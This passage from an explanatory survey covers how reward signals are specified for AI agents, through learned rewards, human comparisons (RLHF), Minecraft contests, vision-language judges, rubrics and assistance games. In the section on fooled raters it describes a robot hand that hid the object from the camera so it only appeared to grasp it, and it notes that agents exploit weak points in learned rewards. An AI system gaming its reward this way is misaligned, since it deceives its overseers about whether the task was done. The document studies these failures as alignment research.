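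The arrangements task, with its 36 instructions, was a harder test because the agent had to learn shapes that can appear anywhere on the board and in any orientation. The reward model learned from 100,000 examples, about one in 3,900 of the 390 million correct boards. The researchers trained ten pairs of agent and reward model and kept the pair whose agent earned the most reward from its model. Of the 200 finished boards they checked, 58% had the right shape. The agent succeeded in 92% of episodes with four blocks but in only 24% of those with eight, where four blocks of another colour lay in the way. When it failed, it had usually worked towards the right shape and got stuck. This suggests that the reward model had learned the right shapes and that the failures came from the policy. However, nobody could measure how often the model was right, because there was no programmed reward to compare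 it with.

Another experiment used the relations task to test whether a learned reward still works after the world changes. After training, the team made all red squares immovable. Almost every instruction was still possible, but many required a new approach, such as bringing the circle to the square. On instructions that mentioned a red square, success fell from 98% to 52%. The team then froze the reward model and let the agent practise in the changed world with no new examples, and success rose to 69.3%. This recovered less than half of the loss, but the old reward model was still useful because a correct board looks the same whether or not the square can move. An agent trained only to copy actions would have had no reward to practise with.

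### Learning from comparisons

Examples require someone who can produce or find a good result. Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore asked people only to compare pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. For each pair, a person chose the better clip, called it a tie, or declined to answer.

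A reward model turns these choices into numbers. It predicts a reward for every moment of a clip, and the clip's total is R. The probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It has the same form as the maximum-entropy formula, with two clips in place of all possible trajectories. Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total reward of 3 and clip B a total reward of 2. It then predicts that the person will choose A with probability 0.73. The penalty is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the person chooses B. Training changes the network to reduce the sum of the penalties, so a surprising answer has more influence than an expected one.

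Adding 10 to both totals would not change the predicted 0.73, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so Christiano and colleagues fixed the average reward at zero. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 0.71 and limits the effect of a careless click.

The agent trains on the predicted reward while people continue to compare clips of its latest behaviour. The researchers trained three reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They also stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, so that the environment would not reveal the goal, as Hopper's had.

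On eight simulated robot tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough for agents to perform nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents learned a good deal in most of the games, but in Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than a similar algorithm trained on the game's own score. A beginner rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it seldom scores, but people preferred any clip that showed progress towards overtaking.

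The backflip had no true reward to match. The simulated robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after about 900 comparisons, which took one of the researchers less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, using the robot's rotation, height and speed, and that it produced a much less elegant flip. In this case people clearly recognised a good backflip better than they could define one, but a single trick and a single handwritten reward do not show that comparisons are generally quicker.

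Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for using comparisons instead of scores. People compare more consistently than they score. Comparisons also worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, even when a program supplied both without error, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the team collected all of them at the start, the reward model was trained only on the agent's clumsy early behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, agents with such a reward sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. People therefore have to keep judging as the agent changes, and can't collect one set of comparisons and reuse it indefinitely.

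Researchers later applied the method to language models. Shah and colleagues mention an early success from 2020, in which a model learned to summarise by imitating human summaries and then from people's comparisons between summaries. Developers then used the method for chatbots. People read a request and two answers and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, then train the language model to raise the predicted reward. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way before its release in 2022, and the technique, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard part of building chatbots. It suits requests that have no correct answer to check against, such as help with a difficult letter.

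### Four tasks in plain English

The BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 tested such methods on tasks that their organisers had chosen for being hard to score with a program. Each task came as a short description in English, with no reward function:

- find a cave;
- make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it;
- build a pen beside a village house and enclose at least two animals of the same kind;
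- build a new house in the style of the village, without harming the village.

The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task, and teams could use any method. To rank the agents, people watched videos of two agents in the same Minecraft world and chose which had done the task better. TrueSkill, a rating system much like the one used in chess, turned these choices into scores. Beating a strong opponent raises an agent's score more than beating a weak one, and the system also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The organisers then shifted and rescaled the scores on each task so that the average was 0. A score therefore compares an agent only with others in the same contest, and scores from different years are not comparable.

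In 2021 the three best teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55 over the four tasks. The organisers' baseline, which copied the recorded players, scored −0.21. The ranking included no human players, but *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that even the best agents found caves far less often than people do, and that no team made much progress on building a house.

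The winning team, KAIROS, had people label about 82,000 images to train a network to recognise caves, animals and mountains, and then wrote much of the behaviour by hand. The third-placed team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model on comparisons, but it ran short of time and had a program make them instead of people. The program always preferred a human player's clip to the agent's, the agent's clip to a random player's, and a later clip to an earlier one. The reward model predicted these choices with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it brought no visible improvement, and the team left it out of the final entry. The model could have predicted the choices without learning anything about the tasks, since a skilled player's clip differs from a clumsy agent's in many unrelated ways. The result shows that a reward model can be accurate on its own data and still be useless for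 training, but it is not evidence against human comparisons, since people made none of these.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives average scores of 2.43 and 2.17 for the two expert players who joined the ranking in 2022. The best agent, from the team GoUp, scored 0.73, and the runner-up scored 0.13. The baseline scored −0.32, and an agent that pressed keys at random scored −1.35. GoUp used trained networks to spot caves, animals and flat ground, and scripts for much of the rest, including fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors. Two teams learned rewards from preferences and scored close to the baseline, at −0.36 and −0.38. One of them, the previous winner KAIROS, came ninth after moving to a method closer to the contest's purpose.

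Handwritten behaviour thus beat learned rewards in a contest meant to promote learning from people. The contest's conditions made learning hard, because the organisers retrained the finalists' agents on a single, rather old graphics card, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. GoUp's result is also not evidence for programmed rewards, because its code built a house but did not score it. People still judged how good the house was by comparing videos.

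*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) published the material from the contests for others to use. It contains 361 hours of people doing the tasks, in 13,928 videos, and 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 contest. The judges had also answered more detailed questions, and no agent beat the human players on any of them. GoUp's agent created waterfalls nearly as reliably as people did, but it chose poor places for them and took poor pictures, which a check for falling water would have missed.

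### Results since the contests

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, report large gains on two of the tasks. Their system, Mirror, contains a video model trained on 2,946 hours of recorded Minecraft play and then on the BASALT recordings of each task. From what the agent has seen so far, the video model generates a short video of what a skilled player would see next. A second network guesses which key presses and mouse movements would produce what the video shows. This network starts with random guesses and learns from the effects of its own actions, and five hours of play in the game were enough. In a variant, the second network learned from recordings that include the players' key presses.

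The researchers scored each agent against fixed criteria in 11 test worlds. The table shows the success rates, with GoUp's 2022 agent for comparison.

| Task | Mirror | Mirror with recorded key presses | GoUp | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 91% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| Village house | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

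Each task was tested in 11 worlds, so one more success raises the success rate by nine percentage points, and only large differences mean much. Performance at finding a cave is now close to human level. None of the learned agents compared, including several other recent Minecraft models, successfully built a pen or a house. GoUp's successes on the last three tasks came from its scripts.

The house results also show that the choice of measure matters. By the fixed criteria, GoUp's scripted house was almost as successful as human players' houses, at 91% against 100%. In the 2022 comparisons it scored far lower, at 1.11 against 2.28 and 2.34. The two evaluations differed in other ways, but a likely reason is that a pass mark records only whether a house is acceptable, while people comparing two houses also see how much better one is.

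Mirror learns what to do from recordings and never computes a reward. This supports the claim that examples can convey a task nobody has defined. One reason to turn examples into a reward first is that an agent can then practise when copying fails, as it did with the immovable squares. Another is that people can supply a reward for things they cannot demonstrate, such as the backflip. The case for a learned reward is less obvious for a Minecraft house, which people can build themselves.

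### Fooled raters, thin answers and cost

A person who compares videos can judge only what the videos show. OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera. It only appeared to be holding the object, and the raters approved. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see. This was a sensible fix, but someone had to notice the trick first, and the next trick may need a different fix. The problem gets worse when raters do not understand the task well, because the reward can be only as good as their sense of what looks right.

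Defenders can point out that programs can be exploited similarly, as the boat race showed, and that people at least notice when something looks odd. If raters keep making comparisons, the reward model can learn from their answers when they see through a trick and prefer an honest attempt. This helps only with tricks that a person can detect, though a longer clip, a second camera or more knowledge of the task can help raters detect more of them. An agent trained hard against any learned reward will still tend to find the reward's weak points.

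Comparisons also carry little information. A choice between two clips gives at most one bit, so the 900 answers behind the backflip amount to at most about 113 bytes. Ties often give the reward model even less. In the 2021 contest, raters called 80% of the pairs a draw. In 2022, with different raters, the share of draws ranged from 28% for caves to 44% for animal pens. Two agents that both fail to build a pen look equally bad, and comparing them gives no information about what a good pen would be.

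One reply is to choose the questions well. Christiano and colleagues asked about pairs on which their reward models disagreed, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Another reply is to ask more about each pair. In the 2022 contest, judges answered about nine questions per pair of videos and explained their choice in writing. A third is to combine comparisons with demonstrations, which show an untrained agent what success looks like before there are any good attempts to compare. KAIROS did this in 2022 with little success, though on a very small budget.

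The cost of comparisons depends mostly on how long raters take to see the difference. Christiano and colleagues' raters needed three to five seconds per pair of clips. At the American minimum wage, the 5,000 or so comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36, while the computing cost about $25. In BASALT the videos ran for minutes, and the 3,049 comparisons took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each, including time spent answering extra questions. At that speed, 900 comparisons would take 80 hours instead of one, and the contest's ten hours of feedback would yield about 110. The organisers also discarded 417 other answers for poor quality.

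A reward model can spread this effort over many episodes. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience, and AGILE's reward model handled instructions for which it had seen no examples. But those instructions used words from its training, in a world of coloured shapes. The reward model for the backflip would not help with a cartwheel, nor would one for village houses help with a bridge. People had to teach each of these networks from scratch what they mean by a circle, a flip or a house.

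## The case for having a model judge the result against the instruction

A set of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures includes circles, flips and village houses under those names, so a network trained on it might be able to score a result even for a task that nobody has labelled. A judge is a language or vision-language model that scores outcomes this way during training. It may need only the instruction, whereas AGILE needed examples and the backflip needed comparisons.

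A vision-language model could also judge the village house, which code could not do, because it can answer questions about how a building looks. Language models have become much better at understanding ordinary language, so they could even provide the interpreter that Bahdanau and colleagues lacked in 2018.

### Comparing a picture with a sentence

Several early judges were versions of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks called encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pictures with captions, so that a picture's list points in nearly the same direction as the list for its own caption. The similarity of a picture and a text is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

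Baumli and colleagues turned this similarity into a reward by making the goal compete with other goals. The probability that picture s shows goal c is

p = exp(sim(s, c) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(s, c′) / τ)

where the sum runs over a fixed list of goals, including c itself, and a small τ exaggerates the differences between them. The reward is 1 if p is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the goal is to open the calculator on a phone, and the screen has a similarity of 0.30 with "calculator", 0.27 with "clock" and 0.25 with "calendar". With τ = 0.01, the probability of "calculator" is 0.95, which passes a threshold of 0.9. If the similarity with "clock" were 0.29, the probability would fall to 0.73 and the agent would earn nothing.

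The reward therefore depends on which alternatives the list includes. If the list for the L-shape had "a square" and "a line" but not "a T", a board with a T could pass because "an L" was the closest description available. Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives from other goals that an agent could achieve in the same environment.

In one study, agents were trained to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. They learned only from CLIP's reward, and the true reward was recorded separately as a check. The two rose together, although CLIP's reward was not perfectly accurate and a gap remained. Wording the goal as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open the [app] app", probably because captions describe what a picture shows and seldom give commands. So someone may still have to turn an instruction into a description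 of the finished result.

The team also compared CLIP models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Larger models gave more accurate rewards, and agents trained on those rewards did better at the true task.

Other experiments in 2023 used CLIP to teach a simulated humanoid robot new poses from single sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot learned to kneel, do the splits, sit in the lotus position and stand with raised arms, but it could not competently stand on one leg or cross its arms. Only the largest publicly available CLIP model could teach it to kneel, which fits the trend that Baumli and colleagues found.

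CLIP is still useful because it is fast. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare each camera image with a description of the finished task, then subtracts a penalty for similarity to the starting scene. If the task is to open a drawer, the penalty keeps an image of the closed drawer from earning much reward just because it shows a drawer. This takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about two seconds for a method that first has a vision-language model describe the scene.

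The team tested the score on images from successive stages of successful robot runs. It rose from one stage to the next 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best description-based method. A score that fails to rise in more than a quarter of cases is a poor definition of success, but it can still guide a search, so the team added it to handwritten rewards. They reported faster learning and higher success rates. Their formula also includes a bonus for being near the goal, so it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

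### Judging videos of robots

It can be hard to tell from a single image whether a robot opened a drawer or only pulled at it. Newer vision-language models can answer questions about a whole video. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models as judges of real robots. Each model received an instruction and a video of an attempt, then scored the final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement satisfied). The researchers chose a five-point scale because agents in simulation had learned faster from a network that predicted progress than from one that predicted only success or failure.

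The benchmark contains 2,831 videos, and a person checked the correct score for each. A model's error is the average distance between its scores and the correct ones. Always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common. The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, had an error of 0.69, and the worst had 1.61. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh with 0.91. These models date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones, so the results are a poor guide to the best judge available now.

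GPT-5 mini's rank may also be too high, because the researchers used the model to help create and filter the benchmark's examples of failure. On the 1,000 videos whose scores originally came from people, GPT-5 mini was slightly less accurate than Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, but GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5 mini.

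The lowest error overall, 0.67, came from a version of Qwen3-VL 8B that Lee and colleagues had trained further on about 45,000 scored videos. Existing collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, so the team had to create failures. They paired some videos with new instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure when the instruction was changed to "clean the pot". They also cut successful videos short. Without these extra examples, the error of a smaller version of the judge rose from 0.85 to 1.45. The judge needed labels for training, but it did not need new ones for each task, since the test used task descriptions that were absent from its training.

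Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two new tasks, with rewards from a person, from their own judge or from Gemini. The table gives the success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

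Gemini's reward did not clearly improve the robot's performance on the monkey task, since a single success here is worth five percentage points. The specially trained judge made the robot far better at both tasks without anyone scoring its attempts, though a person's scores worked even better.

A person could easily see Gemini's mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper collapsed beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut. It gave 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer, and 5 to one that ended with the monkey still hanging above the towel. When the researchers asked the model to describe the video with the shut drawer, it correctly listed the objects in the scene but added that the gripper had grasped the handle and pulled. Lee and colleagues suggest that it filled in a typical story from partial evidence. If so, the general knowledge that lets a model judge unfamiliar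 tasks can also lead it to report what usually happens instead of what happened in the video.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a simple way to make a judge stricter. They trained a robot arm on five tasks, including stacking blocks and drawing a circle. Each round used 50 real attempts per task and 500 more generated as video by a network that predicts the effects of the robot's actions. The robot learned to copy the generated attempts that a judge deemed successful, including any failures the judge accepted by mistake.

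The judge was a small Qwen3-VL model that the team had fine-tuned on success labels from real attempts. In a test on 40 human-labelled attempts, the model labelled 8 of the 18 failures as successes when given a plain yes-or-no question. These false positives fell substantially when the team instead counted an attempt as a success only if the model assigned the word "yes" a probability above 0.8. A stricter threshold can also reject more real successes, but this matters less when a computer can easily generate more attempts.

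After two rounds, the robot's success rate rose from 46% to 87%. When it learned from the real attempts alone, the rate rose to 75%. The difference of 12 percentage points shows the value of the generated attempts, not of the threshold by itself.

### From a constitution to a rubric

A written answer leaves no physical result for a judge to check, and a single score for "quality" leaves the judge to decide what quality means. Constitutional AI (2022), from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, was an influential early response. A language model compared two answers and chose the one that better followed a principle from a short written list, the constitution. A reward model then learned from these choices, which replaced people's judgements about which answers were harmful. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

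Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey, count this among the early steps from unstated standards to explicit ones. A constitution applies to every question, while a rubric is a weighted list of criteria for one task. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula combines the marks:

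reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

A criterion with a negative weight describes an error, so meeting it lowers the reward. An answer that meets every positive criterion and makes none of the listed errors scores 1.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deciding how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. Four criteria adapted from the paper's rubric are enough to show how answers are scored. Suppose Answer A calculates 780 correctly and recommends giving all of it, with no warning. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but leaves out the formula.

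| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 5 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | not met | met |
| Recommends the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | met | not met |
| Sum of weights met | | 4 | 9 |
| Reward | | 4/14 = 0.29 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

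Training would make answers like B more likely. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues avoided negative weights by rewording each error as something to avoid. With the same weights, this would add 1 to both answers' totals and to the maximum, giving rewards of 5/15 and 10/15. The change would make no difference to GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group of answers.

### What the criteria add

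Writing rubrics by hand takes a lot of work. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues instead had language models write rubrics from reference answers, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

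The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a model trained with a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. On a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. The same small judge graded answers during training and on HealthBench, so its quirks may account for part of the larger gain. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice test.

In a further comparison, the researchers varied what the judge had to go on during training and tested the results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

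| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer helps about as much as a rubric. Each adds about 8 points alone, and together they add 12. Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer were as useful as those written by humans, which is encouraging because human-written rubrics are expensive.

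The weights mattered less than one would expect from the formula. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria about errors left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are bad at anticipating which errors an answer will contain. In their most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula.

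Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, using 130,000 requests from chatbot users. For each request, several models produced answers of varying quality. A larger model listed the ways an answer could fail and turned them into weighted yes-or-no questions. A judge model scored each answer on each question from 0 to 100, and the team averaged 25 scores for each to reduce noise. When code could check a question exactly, such as whether the letter R appears three times, a program contributed half of that question's score. The totals determined which of two answers was better, and the language model trained on these pairs.

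The most informative comparison used the same judge with and without a checklist. On InFoBench, which tests whether answers satisfy detailed requests, the original model scored 78.1. Training with the judge alone lowered the score to 76.1, while adding the checklist raised it to 84.1, so the gain must come from the checklist rather than the judge's size or general ability. Of the methods tested, only checklists improved results on all five benchmarks, although a conventional reward model did much better than checklists on one of them.

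### Criteria for each pair of answers

A rubric written in advance may miss what separates two good answers. Many methods in Chen and colleagues' survey therefore generate or revise the criteria as they go. One compares the current model's answers with those of a reference model at each step of training and turns the differences into new criteria. Another uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the rubrics.

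Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, write new criteria for every pair of answers:

1. The judge lists the important differences between the two answers.
2. It writes weighted criteria about those differences, following a text of general principles that the team calls a meta-rubric.
3. For each criterion, it gives a verdict from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (much better).
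4. Ordinary code computes the weighted average of the verdicts.

Suppose accuracy has weight 3 and style has weight 1. If the first answer is somewhat more accurate but much worse in style, its score is (3 × 1 + 1 × (−2)) / 4 = 0.25, a narrow win. In training, the system compares each answer in a group with one randomly chosen member, so a group of 16 needs 15 comparisons instead of 120. Code adds or subtracts reward for requirements that it can check exactly, such as a word limit.

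Jia and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks that measure how often a judge picks the better of two answers. It averaged 89.4, compared with 84.3 for the best open scalar reward model (one that outputs a single number), but it had 235 billion parameters and the reward model had 8 billion. The team also compared a judge and a reward model built on the same 8-billion-parameter base. The judge scored 82.6 and the reward model 77.6, again a gap of about five points, although this smaller judge scored below the 84.3 of the best reward model of its size.

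The reward model on that shared base had trained on 26 million comparisons. Jia and colleagues left the judge unchanged and improved the meta-rubric with an automatic search, which edited the text and kept the versions that best matched people's choices on about 2,000 pairs. Going back to the first draft of the meta-rubric lowered the score on one benchmark from 90.7 to 85.4. The system still needs human comparisons, but thousands rather than millions.

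The evidence from training is weaker. Jia and colleagues trained the same language model once with a scalar reward model and once with their rubric-based system. The average score over five public benchmarks was 68.4 with the reward model and 71.3 with the rubrics. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from one benchmark, which tests how well a model grades writing, and the score on another fell by a point.

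### Criteria that people can read and edit

The best argument for rubrics is that people can read and change the standard. In the bicarbonate example, Answer A recommends about five times the reference dose and scores 0.29. An answer that only says "ask a specialist" meets none of the four criteria and scores 0, so training would favour the dangerous answer over the unhelpful one. Anyone reading the rubric can see that this happens because the error subtracts only one point. Changing that weight from −1 to −6 would lower Answer A's score to −1/14, or −0.07, which is below the unhelpful answer's score. This change would not require collecting new comparisons or retraining the judge.

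Rubrics share this advantage with programmed rewards, but they can also include criteria that nobody knows how to program. For the village house, a judge could assess whether the building "looks as if it belongs to the village", and code could check the rest. Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists already combine code and judgement for text.

However, the rubrics that work best are not always the easiest to inspect. When a judge reads all the criteria and gives a single rating, as in Gunjal and colleagues' most successful version, nobody can trace the rating back to particular criteria. They acknowledge that fixed weights are easier to interpret but can be brittle. Nobody is likely to read 20,000 rubrics, so Jia and colleagues' meta-rubric, a single text that governs all the others, is more practical to inspect.

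A model can mark a result incorrectly even when the criterion is clear. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, for example, gave full marks for "the drawer is open" when the drawer was shut.

### The score is still a proxy

Even a well-written rubric gives only a proxy reward. The criteria may leave out something that matters, and the judge may misapply them. Viswanathan and colleagues found such an omission in their early experiments, when the trained model sometimes produced an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They had to give every checklist a criterion requiring a direct response to the request.

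Defenders of rubrics can reply that this repair took little work. The programmer of the village house also had to add a rule for each new kind of bad house, but here one sentence covered 130,000 requests. That is fair, but someone still has to notice each fault before writing a sentence to fix it.

Silver and Sutton's complaint about "prejudgement" applies to the bicarbonate example, where the judge compares advice with criteria from a reference answer and no patient's recovery affects the reward. If the reference answer is wrong, training will teach the model to repeat the mistake.

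Even an accurate judge has learned only what people usually mean by an instruction. It may recognise an L-like shape as reliably as any person, but it can't determine from the instruction and the finished board whether this particular user would accept a J.

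## Ambiguous instructions and the case for keeping the goal uncertain

The user could often clear up an ambiguous instruction in one word, but a program, a reward model or a judge usually fixes the standard before the agent interacts with the user. An agent that maximises a fixed reward gains nothing by asking what the user meant, which is the main reason for keeping the goal uncertain while the agent works.

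### What an instruction can leave out

Some instructions omit what they refer to. Someone who tells a robot arm to "stay away" while it carries a cup of coffee may mean away from the laptop or from the edge of the table. If they mean the laptop, they can make that clear by naming it or by steering the arm around it as a demonstration.

Some instructions use a vague standard. The Minecraft contests asked for a "scenic" picture of a waterfall. No single noun would make "scenic" precise, and users may not know what they mean by it until they have seen a few pictures.

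A clear instruction can still depend on an unstated condition. In an example from Shah and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace, without realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would probably point this out and ask her to confirm, or might even refuse. Nobody can list all such situations in advance, so Shah and colleagues suggest that the assistant should check whenever a person in its place would. This is harder than noticing a missing noun, because Alice's sentence looks complete and the assistant has to know something about her finances to see the problem.

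### A written reward as evidence

A reward written as code can have the same gaps. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. Later the robot drives straight into lava because she wrote no penalty for it.

The view that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wants, which Shah and colleagues share, comes from this team, which includes Stuart Russell. The robot should interpret that evidence in the light of the maps the engineer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour where they test them. As in the study of taxi drivers, each reward is a weighted sum of features. Let w̃ be the weights the engineer wrote, and φ̃ the average feature totals of a robot that follows them on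 the training maps. The probability that her intended weights are w is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the robot sees the written reward. The number β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards she could have written, so the fraction is the probability that someone who intends w would write w̃.

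Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and each cell of dirt carries a penalty of 1. On the training map, the straight route crosses four cells of grass, and the detour crosses six cells of dirt. The engineer can set the penalty for each cell of grass to 2, which sends the robot on the detour, or to 1, which sends it straight. She chooses 2. If the true penalty is 2, the detour is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the straight route is worth 10 − 8 = 2. With β = 1, she would then choose 2 with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e²), or 0.88. If the true penalty is only 1, the detour is still worth 4 but the straight route is worth 6, and the probability that she would choose 2 falls to 0.12. With equal priors, the robot should be 88% sure that the true penalty is 2.

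The training map has no lava, so these numbers stay the same whether the reward for lava is -10, 0 or 10. The robot has learned about grass, but its posterior for lava is the same as its prior, so it correctly remains as uncertain about lava as it was before training.

### Planning for the worst case

The robot still has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose the three values for lava are equally likely. On a new map, the short route crosses two cells of dirt and two of lava, while a detour crosses six of dirt.

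| True weight of lava | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| +10 | 28 | 4 |
| Average | 8 | 4 |
| Worst case | −12 | 4 |

Averaging over possible rewards is equivalent to planning with the average reward, which discards the uncertainty, so a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava just as it would if it treated the written reward as correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled rewards from the posterior and chose the route with the highest reward in the worst case. Finding the worst case separately for each step worked better, because a small sample may not contain any single reward that penalises every doubtful kind of terrain.

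In simulation, this reliably kept the robot out of the lava when it had a feature that identified lava. It also helped when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings and no such feature. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The researchers point out that the cautious robot would also avoid a pot of gold, because it stays away from anything whose value it doesn't know. In a kitchen or a village, that could be nearly everything. The method also fails if the prior gives no weight to anything close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask its designer follow-up questions. This is plausible because the designer knows the true reward "implicitly", as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it, and could answer a question about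 lava at once even though she never thought of it herself.

### Two players and one hidden goal

An assistance game makes this exchange part of the problem that the agent has to solve. The idea dates from 2014 and 2016. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game for two players, a person H and an assistant R, with

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player;
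- a set Θ of possible goals, where each goal θ fixes what earns reward;
- a probability distribution from which the game draws the first state and θ;
- probabilities for the next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a shared reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) and a discount rate γ.

Only the person knows θ. The person's policy depends on the state and θ, while the assistant's can depend only on the history of states and actions. Both try to maximise the same expected discounted return.

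For the L-shape, θ could specify whether a J counts. If the assistant builds a J and the user removes a block, the assistant learns something about θ even if the user says nothing. Asking the user a question can also raise the shared return. The reward depends on θ and not on the user's approval, so deceiving the user can't raise the return. For example, a robot hand that only appeared to hold an object would get no reward.

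### A house only one player can see

Before 2025, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, with about 20 possible goals at most. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in a simplified Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The goal is a house, taken from a collection that people had built, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. The person sees the plan and the assistant doesn't. If d is the edit distance, meaning the smallest number of blocks that the players must place or break to finish the house, the reward for moving from state s to s′ is

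R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct block earns +1 and a wrong one −1. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, but its text confirms these values.)

The researchers first trained assistants with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns from rewards alone. For training and testing, they used a simulated person, a network that had learned to copy human players. The table shows averages over 1,000 houses not used in training.

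| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

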